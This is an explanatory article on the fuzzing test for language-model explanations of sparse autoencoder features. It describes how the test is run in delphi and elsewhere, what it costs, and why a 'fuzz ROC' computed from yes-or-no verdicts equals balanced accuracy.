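# Fuzzing scores for feature interpretability: what the fuzz ROC measures and how far it tracks human understanding

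## Features, explanations and the scores given to them

A language model such as GPT-2 processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To work out what these numbers represent, interpretability researchers commonly split them into simpler units, have a second language model write a short description of each unit, and then test the description against text. In one such test, called fuzzing, a model is given the description and passages with some tokens marked, and it judges whether the marks fit the description. The "fuzz ROC" measures how well these judgements separate right marks from wrong ones.

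### Sparse autoencoders and their features

Neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, are hard to describe because most of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text, a property called polysemanticity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that each concept occupies a direction spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap. If any one token involves only a few concepts, a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), should be able to learn to separate the concepts.

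An SAE takes the activation vector $x$ for one token, turns it into a list of coefficients $c$ that is usually much longer than $x$, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$c=\mathrm{ReLU}(Mx+b),\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i c_i f_i$$

Here $M$ and $b$ are learned weights, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and each $f_i$ is a learned direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$$

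in which the squared error rewards a faithful copy of $x$ and the penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards making that copy from few non-zero coefficients. Some later SAEs drop the penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest coefficients for each token.

A feature, which some papers call a "latent", is one unit of the SAE, corresponding to one index $i$ in the sum. Its activation on a token is the coefficient $c_i$, which is zero on nearly all tokens. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used SAEs with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. An average of 30 to 66 of those features are active on a given token, depending on the layer, or at most about one in two thousand.

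Features can be quite specific. Cunningham and colleagues found one that is active mainly on apostrophes, but not on all of them. A different feature is active on the apostrophe in words like "don't" and "won't". Removing the first feature's contribution reduced the model's prediction of the letter "s" the most, as one would expect if the feature helps the model write "let's". The label "apostrophes" would therefore be roughly right but miss part of the pattern.

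A person can study one feature this way in an afternoon. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and an SAE with 131,000 features at every layer gives about 5.5 million features in total. Even at five minutes each, somebody working 1,800 hours a year would need about 250 years to label them. Researchers are therefore interested in having language models write the labels, and in checking those labels without human readers.

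### The explainer and the scorer

The usual pipeline uses a language model in two roles, explainer and scorer. The explainer is given passages in which a feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. The scorer is given the explanation and a fresh set of examples, and uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. The explanation gets a high score if these predictions match the true activations. One model can fill both roles, as long as the scorer starts from the explanation alone.

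In Paulo and colleagues' example, the passages include "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer describes the feature as prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often with a sense of return or reversal. The scorer must then pick the activating passages from a list that also contains unrelated text, such as a line about frozen pizzas.

This arrangement began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, then use each explanation to predict the neuron's activation on every token of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20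 that activated each neuron most. Because a neuron may rarely activate on random text, the team also reported a "top-and-random" score, calculated on a mixture of top-activating and random passages.

When OpenAI announced the work, it released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that the vast majority scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Polysemanticity was one likely cause of the low scores, since no short phrase can cover a neuron that responds to several unrelated things.

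SAE features were supposed to avoid that problem, and Cunningham and colleagues used simulation to test this. Their features outscored neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, although the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one. The individual scores still look low to a newcomer. Among the first five features of one layer, the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no prediction.

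### Why the test became a yes-or-no question

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for studying language models, proposed detection and fuzzing, two tests that take less compute, and released code for both. Paulo and colleagues describe the tests more fully in a paper presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025.

Cost was part of the motive. EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues later put the cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B at $676 for fuzzing, $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation, and $18,700 for simulation in which the scorer predicts token by token. The cheapest form of simulation needs access to probabilities that many commercial providers withhold.

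The other motive was Paulo and colleagues' view that an explanation should serve as a binary classifier, separating text in which the feature is active from text in which it is not. They reason that a feature this sparse is mostly zeros, so a crude predictor could capture most of the variance by outputting the feature's average non-zero activation when it expects the feature to be active, and zero otherwise.

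One can check this with a line of algebra. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and its activations on those tokens have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A yes-or-no predictor that is always right then captures this share of the total variance:

$$\frac{(1-p)\mu^2}{(1-p)\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

For a feature active on nearly every token, the share is close to zero, and knowing when the feature is active helps very little in predicting its activation. For a sparse feature, the share approaches $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, which is 80% if the standard deviation is half the mean and 50% if the two are equal. The argument therefore depends mostly on sparsity, but it also requires the non-zero activations to be fairly similar in size. When they vary a lot, a test that ignores activation strength loses meaningful information.

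Treating the explanation as a classifier also shows whether it is too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, because it covers every activation (high recall) but also many cases where the feature is inactive (low precision). The explanation "stop after don't" is too narrow, because it misses the cases with "won't". Simulation tends to score the broad explanation well, because predicting activity on every "stop" can still give a high correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) had similarly treated an explanation as the claim that a neuron is active on "all and only" the strings that refer to some concept.

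But asking for a yes or no doesn't remove the leniency. EleutherAI conceded in the same post that detection and fuzzing also favour recall when the inactive examples are random text. A random passage seldom contains "stop", so it can't test whether an explanation is right about which occurrences of the word activate the feature.

### Three tests on one sentence

In an invented example, a feature is active on "bank" when the word means the edge of a river, and its explanation is the slightly imprecise "words about riversides". In the sentence "She sat on the bank and watched the boats", each word is one token, and the feature's true activation is 6 on "bank" and 0 everywhere else.

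| Test | What the scorer sees | What it answers | A good answer here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | the sentence as a list of tokens | a predicted activation for each token | high on "bank", zero elsewhere |
| Detection | the plain sentence | does the feature occur anywhere in it? | yes |
| Fuzzing, right mark | `She sat on the <<bank>> and watched the boats.` | does the marked token fit the explanation? | yes |
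| Fuzzing, wrong mark | `She sat on the bank and <<watched>> the boats.` | does the marked token fit the explanation? | no |

The loose explanation affects the score differently in each row. In simulation, the scorer might well predict 8 on "bank" and 4 on "boats", which would lower the correlation for this sentence to 0.88. In detection, the looseness has no effect, because "yes" is correct whichever word prompted it. In fuzzing, the effect depends on which word is wrongly marked. The scorer can easily reject a mark on "watched" but could accept one on "boats". Real scores pool many passages, and most current pipelines put the wrong marks in passages where the feature is inactive throughout.

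The scores of real features diverge in the same way. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scorer could see that a marked "is" fitted the explanation, but without marks it couldn't tell which sentences activated the feature, because linking verbs appear nearly everywhere. Another feature, explained as web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Simulation required the scorer to work out which pieces of an address were active, while fuzzing only required it to notice whether the marks were on an address.

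Across 800 explanations, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, against 0.44 for detection scores. Fuzzing is therefore the closer substitute for simulation, the older test, and both focus on tokens more than contexts. The web-address case shows how much easier fuzzing can be than simulation, since the scorer only has to judge tokens that have already been chosen.

The name "fuzzing" comes from software testing, where it means feeding a program random or malformed input to see whether it breaks. "Fuzz ROC" is shorthand for a kind of plot in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). These plots show ROC curves for the fuzzing verdicts on SAE features at different layers of the Pythia language models. An ROC curve shows how many true cases a classifier accepts at each level of false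 alarms. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

### Explanation, feature or autoencoder

The scorer tests an explanation. Treating the result as an evaluation of the feature, or an average of many results as an evaluation of the whole SAE, requires further assumptions, though people often do both.

A feature's fuzzing score depends on which explanation it is given. Paulo and colleagues compared two explanations of a feature active on words like "buffer". The one written from the feature's strongest activations described the concept of a buffer and scored 0.80. The one written from examples across the whole range of activation strengths also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and scored 0.95. For a feature related to food and leftovers, the explanation from the strongest activations scored higher, at 0.89, while the one from a broad sample was a vague remark about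 prepositions and articles and scored 0.57.

A low score may therefore mean only that the explainer did a poor job. It may also mean that the feature has no simple description in terms of the text it responds to. Paulo and colleagues mention a feature, with a detection score of 0.6, that makes the model write words associated with reputation, though the passages that activate it have no obvious theme. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) object to relying on written explanations at all. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and so tell activating passages from others, even if no one can put the pattern into a sentence. They test features by showing a judge several activating examples and one non-activating intruder, with no explanation.

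A high score is better evidence about the feature than a low one, because at least one short description was enough to predict the feature's activity on the test examples. It is more like a lower bound on how well the feature can be explained than a measurement of it, and a better explainer might raise the score. This assumes that the scorer succeeded because of the explanation.

The score for a whole SAE is an average over a sample of its features. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 per SAE. SAEBench, a widely used set of benchmarks for SAEs, takes a related approach. Its interpretability score is the share of held-out sequences for which a language model correctly predicts whether a feature is active, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility* (2025). Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that researchers use such averages to choose between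 SAEs and between explainers. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists fuzzing among its score types. An average of this kind is higher for SAEs whose features are easy to put into words, but it doesn't measure whether those features matter to the model's own computation.

When a paper or a website reports a high fuzz ROC, how much can we conclude about the explanation, the feature or the SAE? Would a person who read the explanation understand what the feature responds to?

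## How a fuzzing test is run

EleutherAI maintains the fuzzing code in a library called delphi. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls delphi the current standard for labelling SAE features. Paulo and colleagues used an early version in their experiments. Several choices in their procedure change the score, including the text on which they record activations and the model that does the scoring.

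### Collecting the activations

Paulo and colleagues ran the model on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a dataset for training language models, in 256-token sequences and saved the activations of the SAE features. For Gemma, they discarded the activations on the special token that opens each sequence, because Gemma's SAEs had not been trained on it.

Ten million tokens should be plenty for most features, but some features are active far more often than others. If 30 to 66 of 131,000 features are active on each token, the average feature is active between 2,300 and 5,000 times in the sample. In the 131,000-feature SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, however, about 30% of features were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active.

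A test that shows 40 passages to the explainer and another 100 to the scorer needs 140 activating passages per feature, and the example configuration in EleutherAI's earlier guide to delphi includes only features with at least 200. With a cut-off of 200, the average score for one of these SAEs would cover roughly the most active 70% of its features.

The number of features that drop out depends on the text. When Paulo and colleagues switched to the Pile, a dataset closer to the SAEs' training data, the share active 200 times or fewer fell to 15%, and only 1% were never active. Lengthening the sequences to 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, reduced the share of inactive features on RedPajama-v2 from 15% to 5%. Active features scored similarly on both datasets, so the choice of text affects which features can be tested more than how well they score.

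Next, the pipeline cuts the text into windows of 32 tokens, with the active tokens at any position. Short windows keep the prompts cheap and leave room for many examples. But the explainer receives no text from outside the windows, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to miss features that depend on longer contexts. Longer windows would require fewer examples per prompt, or a stronger and more expensive explainer. Modest changes in window length made little difference to the average score, but most of the features in that average already seem to need no more than 32 tokens.

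### Choosing examples for the explainer

The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 text windows in which the feature activates. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each window gives their activation strengths. The explainer is instructed to describe the common pattern briefly and may ignore uninformative examples.

Paulo and colleagues varied the main settings on a testbed of more than 500 features and reported the median fuzzing accuracy for each setting. Explanations assigned at random scored 0.51.

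| Setting | Median fuzzing score |
|---|---|
| Number of examples for the explainer | 10: 0.73; 20: 0.74; 40: 0.76; 60: 0.75 |
| Source of those examples | strongest activations: 0.73; random: 0.76; all deciles: 0.77 |
| Who writes the explanation | Llama 8B: 0.70; Llama 70B: 0.76; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.75; a human: 0.75 |
| Which model scores it | Llama 8B: 0.70; Llama 70B: 0.76; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.76 |

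Most of these differences are small compared with the spread between features, since the middle half of features ranged from 0.67 to 0.86 in the standard set-up. Forty examples seem to be enough. Leaving out the activation strengths lowered the median by only 0.01, and asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't raise it, though it took much longer. The human wrote explanations for only 100 features, so that comparison is less precise than the others.

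The choice of examples affects the explanation. One option is to show the explainer only the windows where the feature is most active. Another is to sort all activating windows by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and draw from each. The strongest activations usually show the clearest pattern and produce short, specific explanations. Paulo and colleagues found that these explanations were better at rejecting text where the feature is inactive, but that they missed more of the weaker activations. Sampling from every decile covers the weaker activations, but the examples may not show a clear pattern.

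An explanation written only from a feature's strongest examples can miss some of what activates the feature. For the "buffer" feature, that explanation was "something that separates, shields, or protects one thing from another", which fits the word "buffer" but leaves out "buff" and "Buffy". As a result, it scored 0.15 lower on fuzzing than the explanation written from the broader sample, and 0.19 lower on detection (0.74 against 0.93). The feature apparently responds to a string of letters at least as much as to a concept, which its top activations don't show.

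For the food feature, the explanation written from the broad sample missed the theme and did barely better than guessing on either test (0.57 on fuzzing, 0.54 on detection), while the one written from the strongest activations scored 0.89 on both. The medians of 0.73 and 0.77 don't show that individual features can differ this much in both directions.

Broad sampling has an advantage partly because of how the test is built. Paulo and colleagues score every explanation on activating windows drawn equally from all ten deciles, which favors an explainer that has seen examples from all ten. They note that a test using only the strongest activations would not reveal the weakness of explanations written from top examples. EleutherAI made the same point in 2024 and also warned that weak activations tend to be less related to the feature's "true" meaning. Someone who cares mainly about what a feature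 does when it is strongly active could therefore reasonably prefer an explanation written from top examples, even if it scores lower.

Scoring takes little compute, so one can also generate an explanation from each kind of sample and keep the one that scores higher. The final score should then come from fresh examples, because the higher of two noisy scores will on average be too high.

### The scorer's prompt

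Delphi splits the activating windows into a set for the explainer and a set for the scorer, so that an explanation can't score well just by describing the passages it was based on. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the scorer's set had 100 activating windows, ten from each decile, and 100 windows in which the feature is inactive. The activating windows have marks on the tokens where the feature is active, and the others have marks on tokens where it isn't.

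The scorer gets the explanation and five shuffled examples at a time. Its instructions describe it as a meticulous linguistics researcher and state that some examples may have the wrong tokens marked. Anywhere from zero to five of the examples can be correct, so four of the answers don't determine the fifth. The strictest rule is that "an example is only correct if every marked token is representative of the feature." The scorer must reply with only a list of ones and zeros in the order of the examples.

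A few worked examples come before the real ones. One set uses the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The passages below are shortened.

| Example | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `Patriots <<tight end>> Rob Gronkowski` | 1 | the marks cover exactly the position named |
| `know this <<about>> offensive line coaches: they are large, demanding <<men>>` | 0 | the sentence is about football, but neither marked word is a position |
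| `LSU <<defensive>> end Isaiah Washington (94) speaks <<to the>>` | 0 | "defensive" could pass, but "to the" can't |
| `<<running backs>> … Defensive <<end>> Carroll Phillips` | 1 | both marks fall on positions |
| `<<tackle>> Byron Bell at <<tackle>> and <<guard>>` | 1 | all the marks fall on positions |

The coaches sentence shows most clearly how fuzzing differs from detection. A scorer that judged by topic alone would accept it, but the worked answer shows that the scorer should check which words are marked. The running backs and tackles are not tight ends, so those examples show that the scorer should read the explanation generously.

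The Isaiah Washington sentence also appears, without marks, in the worked examples for detection. The expected answer there is again 0, even though the sentence mentions a defensive end, which is a football position. Presumably the answers follow the feature's real activity, which the explanation describes only approximately. If so, a scorer that applied the explanation perfectly would still get sentences like this one wrong.

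The rule about every marked token can also count against a reasonable explanation. In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), one feature is active on phrases such as "said in a statement", including the word "in". A person might label it "reporting what someone said", but a scorer that applies this label literally could reject a correct mark because "in" doesn't itself refer to reporting. The explainer's actual label was "Structural elements in discourse, including speech attribution, prepositional phrases, and formal contextual markers". This label is clumsier, but it covers "in", and it scored 0.76 on fuzzing. Explanations that list the minor grammatical elements around a pattern may therefore have an advantage over ones that name the pattern.

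The scorer's ability limits the score. On the same explanations, the median was 0.70 with Llama 8B as the scorer and 0.76 with Llama 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the errors come from the scorer. EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes correlate, and suggested estimating a curve to convert between them. Without such a conversion, a 0.70 from a small scorer and a 0.76 from a large one may reflect equally good explanations.

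### How implementations differ

A "fuzzing score" can come from quite different tests, and the placement of the wrong marks is probably the most important difference.

In the original design of July 2024, EleutherAI put every mark, correct or incorrect, in text where the feature was active. It drew seven windows from each decile and marked five correctly and two incorrectly, for a total of 70 examples per feature. An incorrect example had marks on randomly chosen inactive tokens, equal in number to the active tokens in an average example. EleutherAI used Llama 3 70B as the scorer and reported that fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". It worried that the task was too hard even with wrong tokens picked at random.

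A later version of delphi offers both designs through the `fuzz_type` setting. EleutherAI explains in the code that "default" puts the wrong marks in windows where the feature is inactive, while "active" puts them on the wrong tokens of activating windows. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* follows the default and marks random tokens in inactive windows in the same proportion as in activating ones. Kurochkin and colleagues combine the two designs. Half their examples are activating windows with the right marks, a quarter are activating windows with the wrong marks, and a quarter are inactive windows with random marks.

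| | Paulo and colleagues | Neuronpedia | Kurochkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating windows | 100, ten per decile | 100, ten from each of ten quantiles | up to 64 before marking, all above the median activation |
| Wrong marks | in inactive windows | in inactive windows | half in activating windows, half in inactive ones |
| Examples per prompt | 5 | 5 | up to 8 |
| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B in the main tests | the model named in each request | Qwen3-14B, without reasoning |

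The choice of wrong marks can greatly change the score. All three set-ups use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right marks accepted and the share of wrong marks rejected. A scorer that ignores the marks but always recognises text in which the feature is active would get 1.0 under delphi's default. Under Kurochkin and colleagues' mixture, it would wrongly accept half of the mismarked examples and get 0.75. With "active" fuzzing, it would accept everything and get 0.5, the same as guessing. Papers using different set-ups could therefore correctly report different fuzzing scores for the same explanation and scorer.

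By contrast, other settings make the test easier. Kurochkin and colleagues use only activations above the median, both for the 16 windows they show the explainer and for the test, which leaves out the weak activations that EleutherAI found harder to score. They also centre each 31-token window on an active token, with 15 tokens on either side, and this fixed position could become a clue. A passage with several active tokens yields several overlapping windows, so 64 windows may contain less independent evidence than 64 separate passages would.

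Implementations also need a rule for handling unusable answers. A scorer may return four verdicts for five examples, or a sentence instead of a list. Kurochkin and colleagues add emphasis to the prompt on returning the right number of verdicts, and discard the whole batch if the reply is unreadable or too short. Neuronpedia's code at one point recorded a failed verdict as "no", but a draft revision removes this rule. If that "no" is scored, each failure counts as correct on a wrongly marked example and as an error on a correctly marked one. Discarding the batch avoids this, but it removes the hardest examples from the test if odd text causes most of the failures.

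"Scored with delphi" is an incomplete description of a test, because the defaults have changed. The basic command in EleutherAI's earlier guide runs both fuzzing and detection on a RedPajama-v2 sample, while the one in the documentation for version 0.1.3 runs only detection, on a different dataset. That version can also select harder distractors, which are inactive windows that resemble the activating ones in meaning. Turning this option on automatically switches to an explainer that sees both active and inactive examples. If the score then changes, the cause could be the harder test, the different explanation, or both. Isolating the effect of the harder test requires saving the explanations and scoring the same ones under both settings.

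A useful report of a fuzzing score would therefore give the placement of the wrong marks, the range of activation strengths, the scorer model, the code version, and whether the scorer returned binary verdicts or probabilities. Delphi can record the scorer's log-probabilities, which a ROC curve can use as graded confidence, but Neuronpedia's code leaves this option off and uses the binary verdicts.

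### What the test costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 examples, using two models that were current in 2024. The token counts are per feature, and the dollar amounts are per 100,000 features.

| Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
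| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Fuzzing with Llama is about 5 times cheaper than the fast form of simulation and 28 times cheaper than the slow form. Paulo and colleagues argue that fuzzing on the cheap model should be compared with simulation on the expensive one, because Llama and Claude give similar fuzzing scores but Claude is better at simulation (a median of 0.33 against 0.29). The $31,500 price for fast simulation on Claude is hypothetical, since the method depends on probabilities that commercial providers withhold. The comparison is therefore between $676 for fuzzing on Llama and $219,100 for slow simulation on Claude, a factor of more than 300.

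Most of the cost of fuzzing comes from sending the same text repeatedly. About 14,200 of the 19,600 input tokens are text that a provider could store and reuse between prompts, such as the instructions and worked examples sent with every batch of five. The estimates assume no discount for this reuse. Larger batches would also spread the fixed text over more examples, but the scorer might make more mistakes on a longer list.

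Price comparisons need to account for the number of examples per feature. EleutherAI's price list of July 2024 put detection or fuzzing at $2,540 per million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at $125 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Those prices cover five examples per feature. For 100 examples and 100,000 features, the Claude price becomes about $5,100, close to the later estimate. Paulo and colleagues' tests used 200 examples per feature, twice as many as in their cost table. With 200 examples, scoring all 5.5 million features of Gemma 2 9B would cost around $74,000 with Llama and $680,000 with Claude.

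Running the scorer on one's own hardware avoids the bill but takes time. EleutherAI ran a compressed Llama 3 70B on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card, and each batch of five examples took about 4.3 seconds. At that speed, scoring 200 examples per feature would take just under three minutes if the batches ran one after another, and 100 features would take nearly five hours.

Heap and colleagues used a sample of that size for each SAE, and paid access to Llama for one such sample would cost about $1.35 at 2024 prices. Cost is a constraint for a site that wants to label every feature of a large model, but a paper that reports averages over 100 features has little reason to save money by using few test examples or running the test only once.

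## From verdicts to a ROC score

A fuzzing run produces a list of the scorer's answers for each feature, one per example, to compare with the correct answers. Papers turn this list into a single number in several different ways, and call the result a "fuzzing score" each time. Some of these methods always agree when the scorer answers only yes or no, while others can put the same answers on quite different scales.

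### Counting right and wrong answers

Each answer falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an activating example that the scorer accepts, and a false negative (FN) is an activating example that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is a distractor, here an example with wrong marks, that the scorer accepts, and a true negative (TN) is a distractor that it rejects. Two rates summarise these counts:

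$$t=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad f=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

The true-positive rate $t$ is the share of activating examples that the scorer accepts, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the share of distractors it accepts. A good explanation should give a high $t$ and a low $f$.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of example equal weight, however many there are of each:

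$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{t+(1-f)}{2}$$

Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal when a test has as many distractors as activating examples, but can differ a lot otherwise. EleutherAI's original design had 50 correctly marked and 20 wrongly marked examples per feature. A scorer that accepted every example would have an accuracy of 0.71 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

The F1 score combines $t$, under its other name of recall, with precision, the share of accepted examples that really are activating. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

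$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, so it favours a scorer that accepts too many examples over one that rejects too many. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, accepting everything gives an F1 of 0.67, and random guessing gives about 0.5. An F1 of 0.67 may therefore mean that the explanation didn't help the scorer at all, whereas a balanced accuracy of 0.67 is clearly better than chance.

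### Ranking examples by confidence

All these measures start from yes-or-no answers, which don't show how a scorer's confidence varies between examples. A language model's output contains some of this information. When the model writes a 1 or a 0, it assigns a probability to each, and the probability of a 1 can serve as its confidence that the marks are right.

Suppose a scorer judges five activating examples and five distractors, with these confidences:

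| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |

If every confidence above 0.5 counts as a yes, the scorer accepts four of the five activating examples and one of the five distractors. Then $t=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, and balanced accuracy, accuracy and F1 are all 0.80. A stricter scorer with the same confidences might use a threshold of 0.85. It would accept one activating example and no distractors, for a balanced accuracy of 0.60, even though the explanation and the ranking of the examples are the same.

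The ROC curve avoids choosing a threshold by using all of them. It plots $t$ against $f$ as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. In the example, the curve starts at the bottom left, rises by 0.2 each time the threshold passes an activating example, and moves right by 0.2 each time it passes a distractor. Its height is 0.6 at the first distractor, 0.8 at the second, and 1 at the remaining three. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is therefore

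$$0.2\times(0.6+0.8+1+1+1)=0.88$$

AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen activating example gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen distractor, with a tie counting as half. The example has five of each, which makes 25 pairs. The activating examples at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 are each higher than all five distractors, the one at 0.6 is higher than four, and the one at 0.3 is higher than three. The activating example is therefore higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which again gives 0.88.

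AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A scorer that gave 0.51 to every activating example and 0.49 to every distractor would have a perfect AUROC. By contrast, the University of Virginia Library's *ROC Curves and AUC for Models Used for Binary Classification* describes a model that assigns 0.5 to every case. Every threshold then accepts either every case or none, so the curve is a straight line between its two end points and the area under it is 0.5.

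### What happens with yes-or-no verdicts

A list of ones and zeros has only two levels of confidence. Software for computing AUROC will accept it, but the resulting curve has just one point between the corners, at $(f,t)$. The area under the two straight lines through that point is

$$\frac{ft}{2}+\frac{(1-f)(1+t)}{2}=\frac{1+t-f}{2}$$

which is exactly the balanced accuracy. In the example, the yes-or-no answers give an "AUROC" of 0.80, compared with 0.88 from the confidences.

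The yes-or-no score differs from the confidence-based score because of tied pairs. The four accepted activating examples all rank above the four rejected distractors, which gives 16 wins. The one rejected activating example ranks below the one accepted distractor, which is a loss. In the other eight pairs, both examples got the same answer, so each pair counts as half a win, for a total of 20 out of 25, or 0.80. Using the scorer's confidences to break those ties could give an AUROC anywhere from 0.64, if all eight were broken wrongly, to 0.96, if all eight were broken correctly. If confidence is informative among examples that got the same answer, as one would usually expect, the true AUROC will be higher than the yes-or-no figure.

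Many pipelines sample the scorer's answers in proportion to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the more likely answer, and this also changes the score. If the scorer in the example did this, it would accept activating examples 66% of the time and distractors 28% of the time, for an average balanced accuracy of 0.69. Neuronpedia uses a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers likelier still and would raise the average to about 0.72. The same ten confidences therefore give 0.88 when ranked, 0.80 when thresholded at 0.5, and an average of about 0.72 when sampled at Neuronpedia's temperature.

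A fuzz ROC measures how well the scorer ranks examples only if the scorer returns graded confidences. With yes-or-no answers, it equals balanced accuracy.

### Which of the two the published studies computed

Most fuzzing scores come from yes-or-no answers. Paulo and colleagues used ones and zeros, with equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, so their accuracy equals both balanced accuracy and the area under the one-point ROC curve. They believe that estimating the scorer's certainty from token probabilities could improve both fuzzing and detection. Neuronpedia's score is also balanced accuracy.

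Two other scores from Paulo and colleagues do use a proper ranking. Embedding scoring ranks passages by how similar their numerical representations are to the explanation's. Surprisal scoring ranks them by how much better a language model predicts them when given the explanation instead of the placeholder "Various unrelated sentences". Both are AUROCs, and the paper's tables list the median embedding score of 0.68 beside the median fuzzing score of 0.76. These two scores don't measure quite the same thing, and the comparison may understate fuzzing's lead, since using graded answers would probably raise its score.

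In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues call their fuzzing score an AUC over token-level predictions. But they use a prompt that follows Paulo and colleagues' to request a list of ones and zeros, and they describe the scores as binary. Unless they also recorded probabilities, which they don't mention, their AUC is balanced accuracy too. Their detection test uses ten activating and ten inactive passages per feature, so a score from yes-or-no answers can only change in steps of 0.05. Many features will therefore get exactly the same score, and having so few examples also adds sampling error.

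The paper that the term "fuzz ROC" comes from is less clear about whether the language model answers yes or no or gives graded confidences. Heap and colleagues plot ROC curves and report AUROCs, using an implementation based on delphi. They write that a language model identifies which examples have the right marks, which could describe either kind of answer. If the answers were yes or no, their AUROCs are balanced accuracies. Comparisons between models within the paper would still be fair, because the same procedure applies to all of them, but the values wouldn't be comparable with an AUROC from graded confidences.

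The shape of a published curve sometimes shows whether the answers behind it were yes-or-no. For a single feature, two straight segments indicate that they were. But each of Heap and colleagues' curves covers 100 features, and the average of 100 two-segment curves that bend at different places can look smooth.

With graded confidences, the score also depends on how one combines the features. Suppose every activating example gets 0.9 and every distractor 0.8 for feature A, while for feature B the confidences are 0.3 and 0.2. Each feature has a perfect AUROC, so the mean is 1. If one pools all the examples into a single curve, B's activating examples rank below A's distractors, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. With yes-or-no answers, the pooled AUROC equals the mean of the separate AUROCs, as long as the number of activating examples is the same for every feature and so is the number of distractors.

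Reversing the test also produces a ranking from coarse verdicts. Van der Ben and colleagues include a measure called purity, from an earlier framework named FADE. The language model labels passages by whether they express the concept in the explanation, and the feature's activation strength ranks them, so the model doesn't need to give graded confidence. The score is average precision, which is high when the most strongly activating passages are the ones with the concept. Unlike fuzzing, purity tests whether strong activations are specific to the concept and doesn't depend on which tokens are marked.

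### What the score hides about rare features

Neither AUROC nor balanced accuracy depends on how common the feature is. In a typical test, half the examples activate the feature, but Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of their data.

Suppose a scorer has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. If the feature is active in 0.1% of windows, then 100,000 windows include 100 active ones, and the scorer accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive windows. The feature is active in under 1% of the 10,080 windows it accepts.

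The table extends this calculation to lower false-positive rates, with the true-positive rate fixed at 0.9. The last three columns give precision, the share of accepted windows in which the feature is active.

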